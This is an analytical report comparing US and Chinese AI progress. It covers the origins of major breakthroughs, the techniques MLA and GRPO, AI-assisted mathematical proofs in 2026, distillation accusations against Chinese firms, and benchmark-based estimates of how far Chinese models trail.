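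Being first at the frontier also requires enough chips to test ideas at large scale, however many papers a country publishes. China's advantage in researchers should grow through the 2030s, as today's students start leading their own teams. But if AI systems take over much of the research before then, the number of researchers will matter less, and the country with more computing power will be able to run more of those systems.

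## Where the major AI breakthroughs have come from

This section looks at who made twelve advances that changed how everybody builds AI, and where they made them. This gives a different view of who leads than counting papers does. People working in China made three of the twelve, two of them for a Chinese company.

### How to count breakthroughs

Anyone counting AI breakthroughs by place of origin should fix the list of advances before looking up where they came from. Otherwise it is too easy to keep adding American or Chinese advances until the answer looks right. The next step is to record, for each advance, the employer's home country, the city where the authors worked and the countries the authors came from. If an advance came from two places, each place gets half the credit.

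Hindsight biases even a list of breakthroughs fixed in advance. People mostly remember the ideas behind today's best products, which are largely language models from American companies. The list therefore omits equally clever ideas that led nowhere or have not yet proved useful. The most important method of 2032 may already be in a 2024 paper that nobody would list today.

*The state of AI in different countries*, an overview from 2023, limits this problem by using a list that experts drew up soon after the events. The steering committee of Stanford's AI Index had picked 22 breakthroughs from 2022, and the overview assigned 13 to the United States, five to Britain, one to China and three to international teams. But the committee belongs to an American university and probably hears most about American work, and a single year is weak evidence of a trend.

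### Twelve advances

| Advance | Year | Employer | City | Where the authors came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet: made neural networks the standard tool for recognising images | 2012 | University of Toronto | Toronto | Soviet Union, Britain |
| Attention: lets a model weigh which words matter for the next one | 2014 | Université de Montréal | Montreal | Belarus, South Korea, France |
| Diffusion models: create images by removing noise step by step | 2015 | Stanford and Berkeley | San Francisco Bay Area | Mostly the United States |
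| ResNet: makes very deep networks trainable | 2015 | Microsoft | Beijing | China |
| Human feedback: trains a model on people's preferences | 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | San Francisco and London | United States, Germany, New Zealand and others |
| Transformer: the design behind today's language models | 2017 | Google | San Francisco Bay Area | India, Germany, Poland, Ukraine and others |
| Scaling laws: predict how much a model gains from more compute | 2020 | OpenAI | San Francisco | Mostly the United States |
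| GPT-3: learns a new task from a few examples in its prompt | 2020 | OpenAI | San Francisco | Mostly the United States |
| AlphaFold 2: predicts the shapes of proteins | 2020 | DeepMind | London | Britain, the United States and others |
| GRPO: makes trial-and-error training cheaper | 2024 | DeepSeek | Hangzhou | China |
| MLA: saves memory when a model runs | 2024 | DeepSeek | Hangzhou | China |
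| o1: reasons at length before it answers | 2024 | OpenAI | San Francisco | Many countries, including China |

By employer, American organisations made eight of the twelve breakthroughs, including those from DeepMind, which Google owns. Canadian universities made two and DeepSeek made two. By place of work, the United States has five and a half, China three, Canada two and Britain one and a half.

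The totals depend heavily on which advances are listed. GRPO and MLA are smaller advances than the transformer, and someone choosing only by impact might replace them with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo and generative adversarial networks, an earlier way of creating images that came from Montreal. China would then have one advance if they are counted by where the work was done, and none if they are counted by the researchers' employer.

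Some of the assignments are also debatable. DeepSeek has its headquarters in Hangzhou but also an office in Beijing, and the GRPO paper's lead author was a Tsinghua student on an internship. OpenAI gets the credit for scaling laws because it used its version to guide how it built GPT-3, but researchers working in California for Baidu, a Chinese company, had published similar findings in 2017.

### ResNet, made in Beijing for Microsoft

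By 2015 researchers expected networks with more layers to recognise images better, but past a certain depth accuracy fell. A team at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory found that an ordinary network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on the images it had trained on. This was odd, because the deeper network could have matched the shallower one if its extra layers had passed their input along unchanged.

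The team redesigned the network to make that easy. Each block of layers calculates only a correction, which the network adds to whatever came in:

output = input + correction

A block with nothing useful to add can learn a correction of zero. During training, the direct path also carries the error signal back to the early layers before it fades. With this change, the team trained a 152-layer network and won the main image-recognition contest of 2015. The transformer uses the same addition around each of its layers, so almost every current language model relies on it.

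ResNet's four authors (Kaiming He, Zhang Xiangyu, Ren Shaoqing and Sun Jian) all came from China. The paper is therefore American if classified by their employer, but Chinese if classified by the city where they worked or by their origin. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2026) does not avoid this problem, because it uses the location of the authors' institutions. For ResNet, that could mean either Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing or its headquarters near Seattle.

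The researchers matter more than their employer for predicting who might do such work again. Kaiming He left for Facebook's research laboratory in California. Sun and Zhang joined the Chinese face-recognition company Megvii, and Ren co-founded the Chinese self-driving start-up Momenta. So most of the team stayed in China, and Chinese companies could also use the method because Microsoft had published it.

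ResNet also counts against the view, common at the time, that China's AI papers were incremental and that the breakthrough ideas came from Europe and the United States. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) repeats a 2018 version of this judgement and quotes experts who complained of a shortage of researchers in fundamental theory and too much attention to areas like facial recognition. That may have been fair to the average paper, but breakthroughs are exceptions. ResNet is weaker evidence about Chinese companies, because an American company funded it.

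### What MLA and GRPO do

DeepSeek paid for its two advances itself. One of them, multi-head latent attention (MLA), reduces the memory a transformer needs for long conversations. A transformer uses all the earlier tokens in a conversation to generate each new one. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. Each layer has many "attention heads", which pick up different relationships between tokens, and each head normally stores its own keys and values. In a long conversation, these can take up more memory than the model itself.

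With MLA, the model stores one short compressed list per token in each layer, from which it can recover what all the heads need. The model underlying DeepSeek's R1 has 128 heads in each layer, working with lists of 128 numbers:

- ordinary attention: 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 stored numbers per token in each layer
- MLA: 512 + 64 = 576 (the extra 64 keep track of word order)

The model has 61 layers, so at two bytes per number, a conversation of 100,000 tokens would need about 400 gigabytes of memory with ordinary attention, as much as five H100 chips have. MLA reduces this to about 7 gigabytes.

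But few developers were still using ordinary attention. Google researchers had already found that groups of heads could share their keys and values. A typical setup with eight groups stores 2,048 numbers. MLA stores less than a third as many, and DeepSeek reported no loss of quality. Moonshot used MLA in its Kimi K2 model, and the French company Mistral used it in Mistral Large 3. American companies may use it too, but most do not publish their designs.

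GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the trial-and-error method described earlier, saves memory during training. The previous standard method, which came from OpenAI, needs a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt should have gone. DeepSeek's researchers dropped the second model and used the group's average score as the estimate:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

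Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the successful reasoning more likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. Developers therefore need tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard.

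DeepSeek used GRPO first on a small mathematics model and then on R1, and Alibaba used it for Qwen3. In the United States, Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, used it for open models, so at least one Chinese method has reached American developers.

Both advances make an existing technique more efficient, which fits DeepSeek's shortage of compute. Epoch AI suggests that companies short of compute have more reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, while a company with a much larger training run loses more if a new design fails. But it also notes that transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute.

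### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, AI models began to settle some of the best-known open problems in mathematics and computer science. These are discoveries made with AI, not advances in how to build it, so they should be counted separately. But they are good evidence of who had the strongest models.

| Problem | What it is about | Laboratory | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
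| Navier–Stokes problem | Whether solutions to the equations of fluid flow stay smooth | OpenAI | September |
| Unique Games Conjecture | How closely a computer can approximate the best answer to many hard problems | OpenAI | 6 October |
| Three-dimensional Ghys conjecture | Whether certain chaotic systems have a simple algebraic form | Shanghai AI Laboratory, with university mathematicians | 15 October |
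| Riemann hypothesis | How the prime numbers are distributed | Anthropic | 20 November |
| VP ≠ VNP | Whether some formulas are inherently slow to calculate | Anthropic, then OpenAI | 23 November |
| Matrix-multiplication exponent | The fewest steps needed to multiply large grids of numbers (about n^2.25 for an n-by-n grid) | OpenAI | 24 November |
| Invariant subspace problem | Whether every operator of a certain kind leaves some smaller space in place | Anthropic | 2 December |

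Two San Francisco companies produced six of the seven breakthroughs. The proofs are sound. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how an outside group ran Anthropic's last result through three such programs.

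Anthropic and OpenAI published their proofs of VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart, as 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* ("Two AI companies publish proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day"). The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the techniques look similar, though Anthropic's proof gives a slightly stronger bound. OpenAI may have hurried out a proof it already had. Either way, at least two companies were ahead of everyone else, so their lead probably did not depend on one company's secret.

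The only Chinese result in the table concerns systems that, at every step, stretch space in some directions and squeeze it in others. In 1995 the French mathematician Étienne Ghys conjectured that when such a system acts on a space described by complex numbers, and preserves that structure, it is equivalent to a simple algebraic system. In *Codimension-one holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphisms*, Jiesong Zhang (2026) proves this whenever the system stretches, or squeezes, in only one complex dimension. That covers every three-dimensional case, because three dimensions can only split into one and two. The conjecture is still open in general in higher dimensions.

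Zhang, who had worked on the problem since his doctorate, used Intern-S2, a model from Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Zhu (2026), in *我科学家首次用中国大模型攻克世界级数学难题* ("Chinese scientists solve a world-class mathematics problem with a Chinese model for the first time"), the model's first attempt was a 400-page report. Some of its ideas came from differential geometry, which Zhang knew less well, and others were dead ends. The team picked out the promising ones and ran the model again, seven times in all. A Peking University team then had AI agents translate the central results into 550,000 lines of Lean in about five days.

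This is serious research, but it is a much smaller achievement than proving the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to do since 1859. Human experts also did more of the work than in the most automated American results. But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that the Riemann proof still seems to have needed the expertise of Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who guided Claude. A specialist can also read Zhang's 18-page proof, whereas experts could not understand Alpöge's outline of his.

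Compute probably explains a good part of the American lead here. OpenAI ran 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Scientists Use Shanghai AI Lab's Scientific Model* (2026). That is about a century of work for a single agent. A Chinese company that has to turn away paying customers would find it hard to justify using that much compute on one problem.

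Different priorities may also explain some of it. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, complained in September that AI companies were treating famous problems as benchmarks. A company that wants the publicity will solve more of these problems than an equally capable one that uses its chips to serve customers. However, at least one Chinese laboratory, Shanghai AI Laboratory, was looking for hard research problems to push its model further.

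Results like these can also come from outside the companies that make the models. Three academics recently used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to find the main ideas for a faster way of computing the shortest network that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. Like ResNet, this result is hard to assign to one place, because the ideas came from a Californian model while the people who chose the problem and checked the answer worked elsewhere. Choosing good problems may become a scarcer skill than solving them. Yang (2026), in *AI证明了黎曼猜想，丘成桐等数学家如何回应* ("AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis: how Yau Shing-Tung and other mathematicians respond"), reports that Yau, a Fields medallist at Tsinghua, says AI is far better at solving problems than at posing important ones. If he is right, China's many researchers will stay useful, provided they have good enough models.

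### Why breakthroughs cluster

One cause is access to compute for experiments. A laboratory that can run only small tests may overlook ideas that work best at large scale, such as the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with training compute, according to Epoch AI. Poleg finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated compute behind the notable models in Epoch AI's database, so laboratories elsewhere are more likely to miss such ideas.

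People who work near each other also exchange knowledge that never gets into papers, such as which experiments failed. In the San Francisco Bay Area they do this partly by changing jobs. OpenAI recruited several of its first researchers from Google, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. California makes these moves easier by not enforcing clauses that stop people from joining a competitor.

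The third cause is funding from backers who can wait years for results. Google covered DeepMind's losses for years. In Canada, the research institute CIFAR began funding a neural-network programme under Geoffrey Hinton in 2004, when most of the field considered the approach a dead end. Hinton's group made AlexNet eight years later. In China, Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and the hedge fund behind DeepSeek gave researchers similar freedom.

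The Bay Area has had all three the longest, which is probably why it leads by so much. London has its place mostly because of DeepMind, which stayed there after Google bought it in 2014. Beijing comes closest to the Bay Area in concentration of people, with Tsinghua and Peking Universities, Moonshot, Z.ai and Microsoft's laboratory all in one city. Hangzhou has Alibaba and Zhejiang University, where DeepSeek's founder studied, but its two entries in the table come from a single company, which suggests that one patient, rich backer can make up for much of what a city lacks.

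Other countries have trained people and produced ideas that larger companies then developed. Much of the team behind Meta's first Llama model worked in Paris, and some of them left to found Mistral with a former DeepMind researcher. A university group in Munich did much of the research behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Without enough compute, these countries have struggled to keep a lead. A few months after AlexNet, its three creators auctioned their tiny company. Baidu was among the bidders, but Google won with $44 million.

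### Does the past predict the next breakthrough?

At the end of 2014, this list would have had two advances on it, both Canadian, and extrapolating from them would have been a mistake. Canada had patient funding and excellent researchers, but Google and others could offer far more money and compute, and they hired many of the best. So the record is a more reliable guide to the future when the causes behind it are stable.

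American companies will probably keep their large lead in compute and money for the next few years, which makes the next major advance more likely to come from one of them.

It is hard to tell from twelve events how much more likely this is. If they were independent random draws, three out of twelve would be consistent with a true Chinese share of anywhere from about 5% to 57%. The real uncertainty is wider, because the same few groups produced several of the advances and someone chose which ones to list. The trend is also hard to read. Chinese companies made none of the first nine advances and two of the last three, but a different author might have left those two out.

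Secrecy distorts this count much as it does the paper counts. OpenAI released o1 without explaining in detail how it trained the model, while DeepSeek's advances are on the list because DeepSeek published them. So the list probably misses more American breakthroughs than Chinese ones.

Being first also matters less if others can follow quickly, as several companies did by releasing reasoning models within months of o1. A Chinese company has a real chance of making one of the next few major advances itself, most likely a method that saves compute or memory.

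## Catching up with less computing power

According to Epoch AI, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute can compensate by finding better methods, copying the leader's methods, or training its models on the leader's outputs. All three save compute, but they narrow the gap only if they help the follower more than the leader. A new method that makes everyone's training twice as efficient leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

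### Finding better methods

Chinese researchers have put more effort into saving compute since the first chip controls. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that after 2022 Chinese research shifted toward compressing models, running them with less compute and fine-tuning only some of their parameters. The controls were probably part of the reason, along with a lack of money.

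Moonshot says that K3's design uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as that of its previous model, K2. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* ("Kimi K3 takes off and Moonshot answers the controversy"; 李, 2026) also quotes a Moonshot manager, Huang Zhenxin, as saying that a new training algorithm gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens as the company would otherwise get out of 40 trillion. Even if the company's own figures are right, Moonshot would need two or three gains of 2.5 times to make up for a tenfold gap in compute (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.6 = 10), and its American competitors would have to make no gains in the meantime.

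The companies with the most compute are unlikely to fall behind in finding new methods, because they can test far more ideas. They can also use Moonshot's ideas, since the company published a detailed technical report on K3. Jin and colleagues found that American researchers work with Chinese open models about as often as Chinese researchers do. Epoch AI therefore thinks that the search for new methods probably favours the companies with the most compute. DeepSeek's MLA and GRPO show that a follower can find valuable methods, but anyone can use them.

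### Copying the leader's methods

Copying takes less compute than inventing because the follower can skip most of the leader's failures. In the earlier hypothetical example, an American company used 40 units of compute on experiments, while its Chinese rival had only 5. Suppose each experiment takes one unit, and two of the American company's 40 ideas work. If the Chinese company finds out which two, it can reproduce them with its 5 units even if three attempts fail.

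Sometimes a follower only needs to know that something is possible. Epoch AI calls this a "four-minute mile" effect, after the time that other runners soon matched once Roger Bannister ran it.

DeepMind showed in late 2020 that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, but at first explained only the outlines of the design. Within seven months a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published its full paper on the same day that the team released RoseTTAFold, so the team had worked without the details. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute to train as AlphaFold 2, though the estimate depends on how efficiently the team used its chips.

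However, training GPT-5 took roughly 22,000 times as much compute as training AlphaFold 2, so an academic team could not reproduce GPT-5 even with complete instructions.

Reasoning models are a better guide to what a company can copy. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and kept much of the method secret. Several other developers released reasoning models within months, some using several times less training compute. DeepSeek released R1 four months after the o1 announcement. Epoch AI has heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks. The real delays were probably longer, because OpenAI must have had o1 working for some time before announcing it.

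Copying alone cannot put a company ahead, because a follower has to wait for something to copy and then needs time to use it:

lag = time until the advance becomes public + time to reproduce it + time to train a new model

Even a company that understood every new method the day it was released might need three months for the training run, and the leader would spend those months improving its own models. Copying also helps both sides, and researchers move in both directions between small laboratories and rich ones.

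A follower can also save computing power by building a model with fewer capabilities. Lawfare cites a Chinese technology blogger who reported that DeepSeek limited its V4 model to text because it was short of computing power and cash.

### Training on the leader's outputs

Distillation helps followers more than the leader, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from and can only use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of its own.

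In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and fine-tunes its own model on them. This is especially useful for hard problems. In trial-and-error training, a model that fails every attempt at a problem learns nothing from it, but a worked solution from a stronger model shows it how to succeed and saves the compute that the failed attempts would have used. In the original, stricter sense, distillation means training a model on the probabilities that another model gives to every possible next token, which outsiders usually can't do because they see only the finished text.

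Some of the clearest results come from DeepSeek, which used R1 to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI writes that these models had access to R1's output probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes training on finished text, which an outside company could also do. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

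| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to R1 in mathematics but was about nine points behind in science. The smallest did well on MATH but scored poorly on GPQA, where guessing among the four possible answers would get about 25%. A small model probably cannot hold enough scientific knowledge, however good its teacher is.

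Epoch AI found that distillation greatly reduced the pretraining compute a model needed for a given score, by several times on GPQA and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH. Such a large difference between two tests suggests that neither is a good guide to general ability. The evidence on broader ability is thin:

- Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so the saving from distillation alone was probably smaller.
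- OpenAI's GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people who compared their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. The small model does worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of knowledge.

From this, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. If it cut the compute needed to a quarter, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could train as if it had two-fifths of it.

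Distilled models may also look better on benchmarks than they are in ordinary use, because developers can collect answers on only the subjects that benchmarks cover. To reason well across many kinds of tasks, a distilled model still needs a lot of trial-and-error training of its own. That training could in principle make it better than the model it learned from, but its developer would have to supply all the computing power for it.

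### The accusations against Chinese companies

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude models in breach of Anthropic's terms. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and an answer. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, suggests that an exchange might contain about 10,000 tokens, which gives a rough idea of how much text each company collected.

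| Company | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | Coding, using tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | Coding, using tools |

MiniMax's total is about thirty times what DeepSeek used to train the Qwen models, and Lambert thinks about 100 billion tokens could noticeably improve the later stages of a model's training. Anthropic also says that MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, which suggests that MiniMax found the answers useful.

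DeepSeek's 1.5 billion tokens are too few to explain much of its success, but it may have used other models too. Just Security reports that in the same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs.

Anthropic argues that distillation makes Chinese progress look like evidence against export controls when it is not. Anthropic supports those controls and competes with the companies it accuses. It has published a summary of its evidence but not the records.

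The White House's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, then took up the issue, warning of "industrial-scale" campaigns in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 22 July, days after the release of K3, he accused Moonshot of developing it by distilling Claude Fable 5. Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that he presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

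华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* ("White House official accuses Kimi of copying Anthropic, Kimi employee hits back") quotes a reply from Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee. Xia joked that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so training a frontier model on Fable's answers in that time would be a Guinness world record. But Fable had been available before Anthropic switched it off in June, and 1 July was only when customers began to regain access. Moonshot could not have pretrained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in the few weeks after Fable's release, so most of what K3 can do cannot have come from Fable. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers for some late fine-tuning.

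Huang denied that K3 copied any existing model and credited its design. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked Moonshot's decision to release the weights, conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance, according to 李. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) reports that other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to K3's technical innovations. 科技日报's *美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (2026) ("US politicians' hype about Kimi K3 distilling Fable is amateurish"), an article in a state-run science newspaper, argues that nobody gets top marks by copying homework. These replies convincingly rebut the claim that K3 is merely a copy, but they do not rule out that distillation helped.

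One test result may suggest that K3 learned from Claude's answers. British and American government institutes found that K3 was far behind the leading American models at offensive cybersecurity, although it does very well on general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 is weak in this area because Anthropic's filters block such questions. But Moonshot may simply have trained K3 less on these tasks. Anthropic has since accused Z.ai of distilling cybersecurity skills from American models, so the filters evidently do not block everything.

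On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

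China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures. But most of its reply, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), defends distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models. So Chinese companies very probably distil American models on a large scale. The "critical core" claim is harder to believe, because distillation does not explain K3's new design or the training runs these companies still have to pay for.

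### The crackdown of autumn 2026

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. The safeguards mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes before an answer, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). A model learns more from this reasoning than from the answer alone. The estimate is Anthropic's own and leaves out any distillation that the company failed to notice.

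The US government has so far relied more on threats. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions and adding companies to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. By mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese developer for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

The safeguards already seem to be slowing at least one company. Z.ai planned a November release for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better protection against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The November rule on renting chips could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major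 models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

The Z.ai delay is probably the best available evidence that distillation matters, because a company that gained little from distillation would not fall behind schedule without it. But this evidence comes from an anonymous source, and large models are often late for other reasons. In the same month, Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says can match models about three or four times as large because of a new design.

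The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two sets of restrictions as a joint threat to Chinese developers. They reinforce each other because a company that cannot learn from a stronger model's answers needs more compute for its own trial and error, and the new rule makes that compute harder to rent. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be difficult to tell which restriction contributed more.

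### How a follower could overtake

A company close behind the leader could overtake it with just one large advance of its own, something like the step to reasoning models, if it kept the advance secret for a while. Chinese developers usually publish their methods, so they would have to become more secretive to gain much of a lead this way.

The leader could also stall. American companies might run out of money for new data centres, or find that larger training runs no longer produce much better models. A follower could then catch up just by copying, and its own ideas might be enough to put it ahead.

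Closing the compute gap would be the most reliable way to overtake the leader, but it would take very fast growth. The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If the leader's compute grows at that rate, a company with a tenth as much would have to grow its compute about 5.2-fold a year to catch up in five years. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of making chips in China, but it is much less sure about what happens after that.

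### When AI does the research

AI that does AI research could widen the lead even if the compute gap stayed the same, because the leading company has the best model to do the research and the most chips to run it on. In April, Epoch AI judged the benefits of using AI for this research to be perhaps noticeable but not game-changing so far, and expected them to grow within a few years.

In October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the figure covers only tasks that researchers delegated, and they may have kept the hardest ones for themselves. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79%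 of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those writing complex code for running models. OpenAI says that people are still central to the work.

This kind of help takes a lot of compute. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year, which is three to six times what a junior researcher at DeepSeek earns. OpenAI pays less than list prices for its own models, but it can't rent the chips it uses this way to customers, and a Chinese company has far fewer chips to spare.

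The two advantages multiply. Suppose a follower's agents are seven months behind OpenAI's and complete 23% of such tasks instead of 46%. If the follower can also run only a tenth as many agents, it gets a twentieth as much work done without human help. The difference in actual progress would be smaller, because extra agents often repeat each other's work and people still have to choose the goals and check the results. But it could still outweigh what the follower saves by copying.

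The counter-argument is that these gains also spread to competitors. Once someone outside the company hears of a method, it is as easy to copy if an AI discovered it as if a person did. Researchers will still change jobs, and the leader will want to sell access to its better models, which other companies can then try to distil. Chinese developers plan to use AI agents for their own research, and those agents could help them reproduce an American advance faster than people could.

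Leaks might keep a follower the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grew. If automated research doubled the speed of progress, a six-month lag would represent as much progress as a one-year lag does now. Leaks could also slow down. A company that gets more from using its best model for research than from selling it might keep that model to itself, so outsiders couldn't train on its answers. And if agents do most of the research, fewer people will understand the new methods and be able to take them to another company.

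## How far Chinese models trail the US frontier

In 2026 the best Chinese models were probably three to eight months behind the best American ones. The range is wide because testers disagree about which tasks to use and what counts as catching up. Their estimates of the lag for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, range from about two to eight months.

### Many tests, one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Several of the main estimates of the lag use item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams, because averaging a model's benchmark results would be misleading. Some benchmarks are much harder than others, and few models have been tested on all of them.

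The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, from a record of which models solved which tasks. It rates a model as stronger for solving hard tasks, and treats a task as hard if only strong models solve it. Because these estimates depend on each other, a computer starts with rough guesses for all of them and adjusts them until they fit the record as closely as possible. The method can also compare two models that took different tests, as long as enough other models took both.

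The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the simplest version, in which the odds of success depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty:

odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) ÷ 400)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding at it, or odds of 1 to 1. An extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds by 10, so an extra 200 points multiplies them by √10, or about 3.2. Odds of 3.2 to 1 are a chance of about 76% (3.2 ÷ 4.2).

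CAISI (2026) found almost exactly this difference between Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which scored 999, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 800. On tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 1,260, about 93%. On tasks that V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 98% of the time, so an easy test can make the two look equal.

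Epoch AI's Capabilities Index works in a similar way, but with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the index also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The models came out nearly 14 months apart, so the American frontier was gaining about 1.5 points a month.

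A single score hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. In late 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test but solved 40% of the tasks on a hacking test, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

### From scores to months

The capability lag is the time between a US model reaching a given score and the first Chinese model matching it. Deciding what counts as a match is harder than it sounds. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking on 25 July. Epoch AI gives them these scores:

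| Model | Score | Error range |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 146.8 | 144.5–148.8 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 145.3 | 141.9–148.4 |

The ranges overlap so much that Qwen3 Thinking could easily be the stronger model. If this counts as a match, China caught up with o3 in 100 days, or about three months. But Epoch treats two scores as equal only if they are within one point, and these are 1.5 points apart. No other Chinese model came close enough that year, so under Epoch's rule China had been behind o3 for over eight months by the end of 2025. The estimated lag therefore changes by more than five months depending on how we treat a difference worth about one month of progress.

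The scores also change as Epoch AI adds test results. In data that Epoch published in 2026, o3 has 147.3 points and DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, has 146.5. Under the one-point rule, DeepSeek did match o3, seven and a half months after o3's release.

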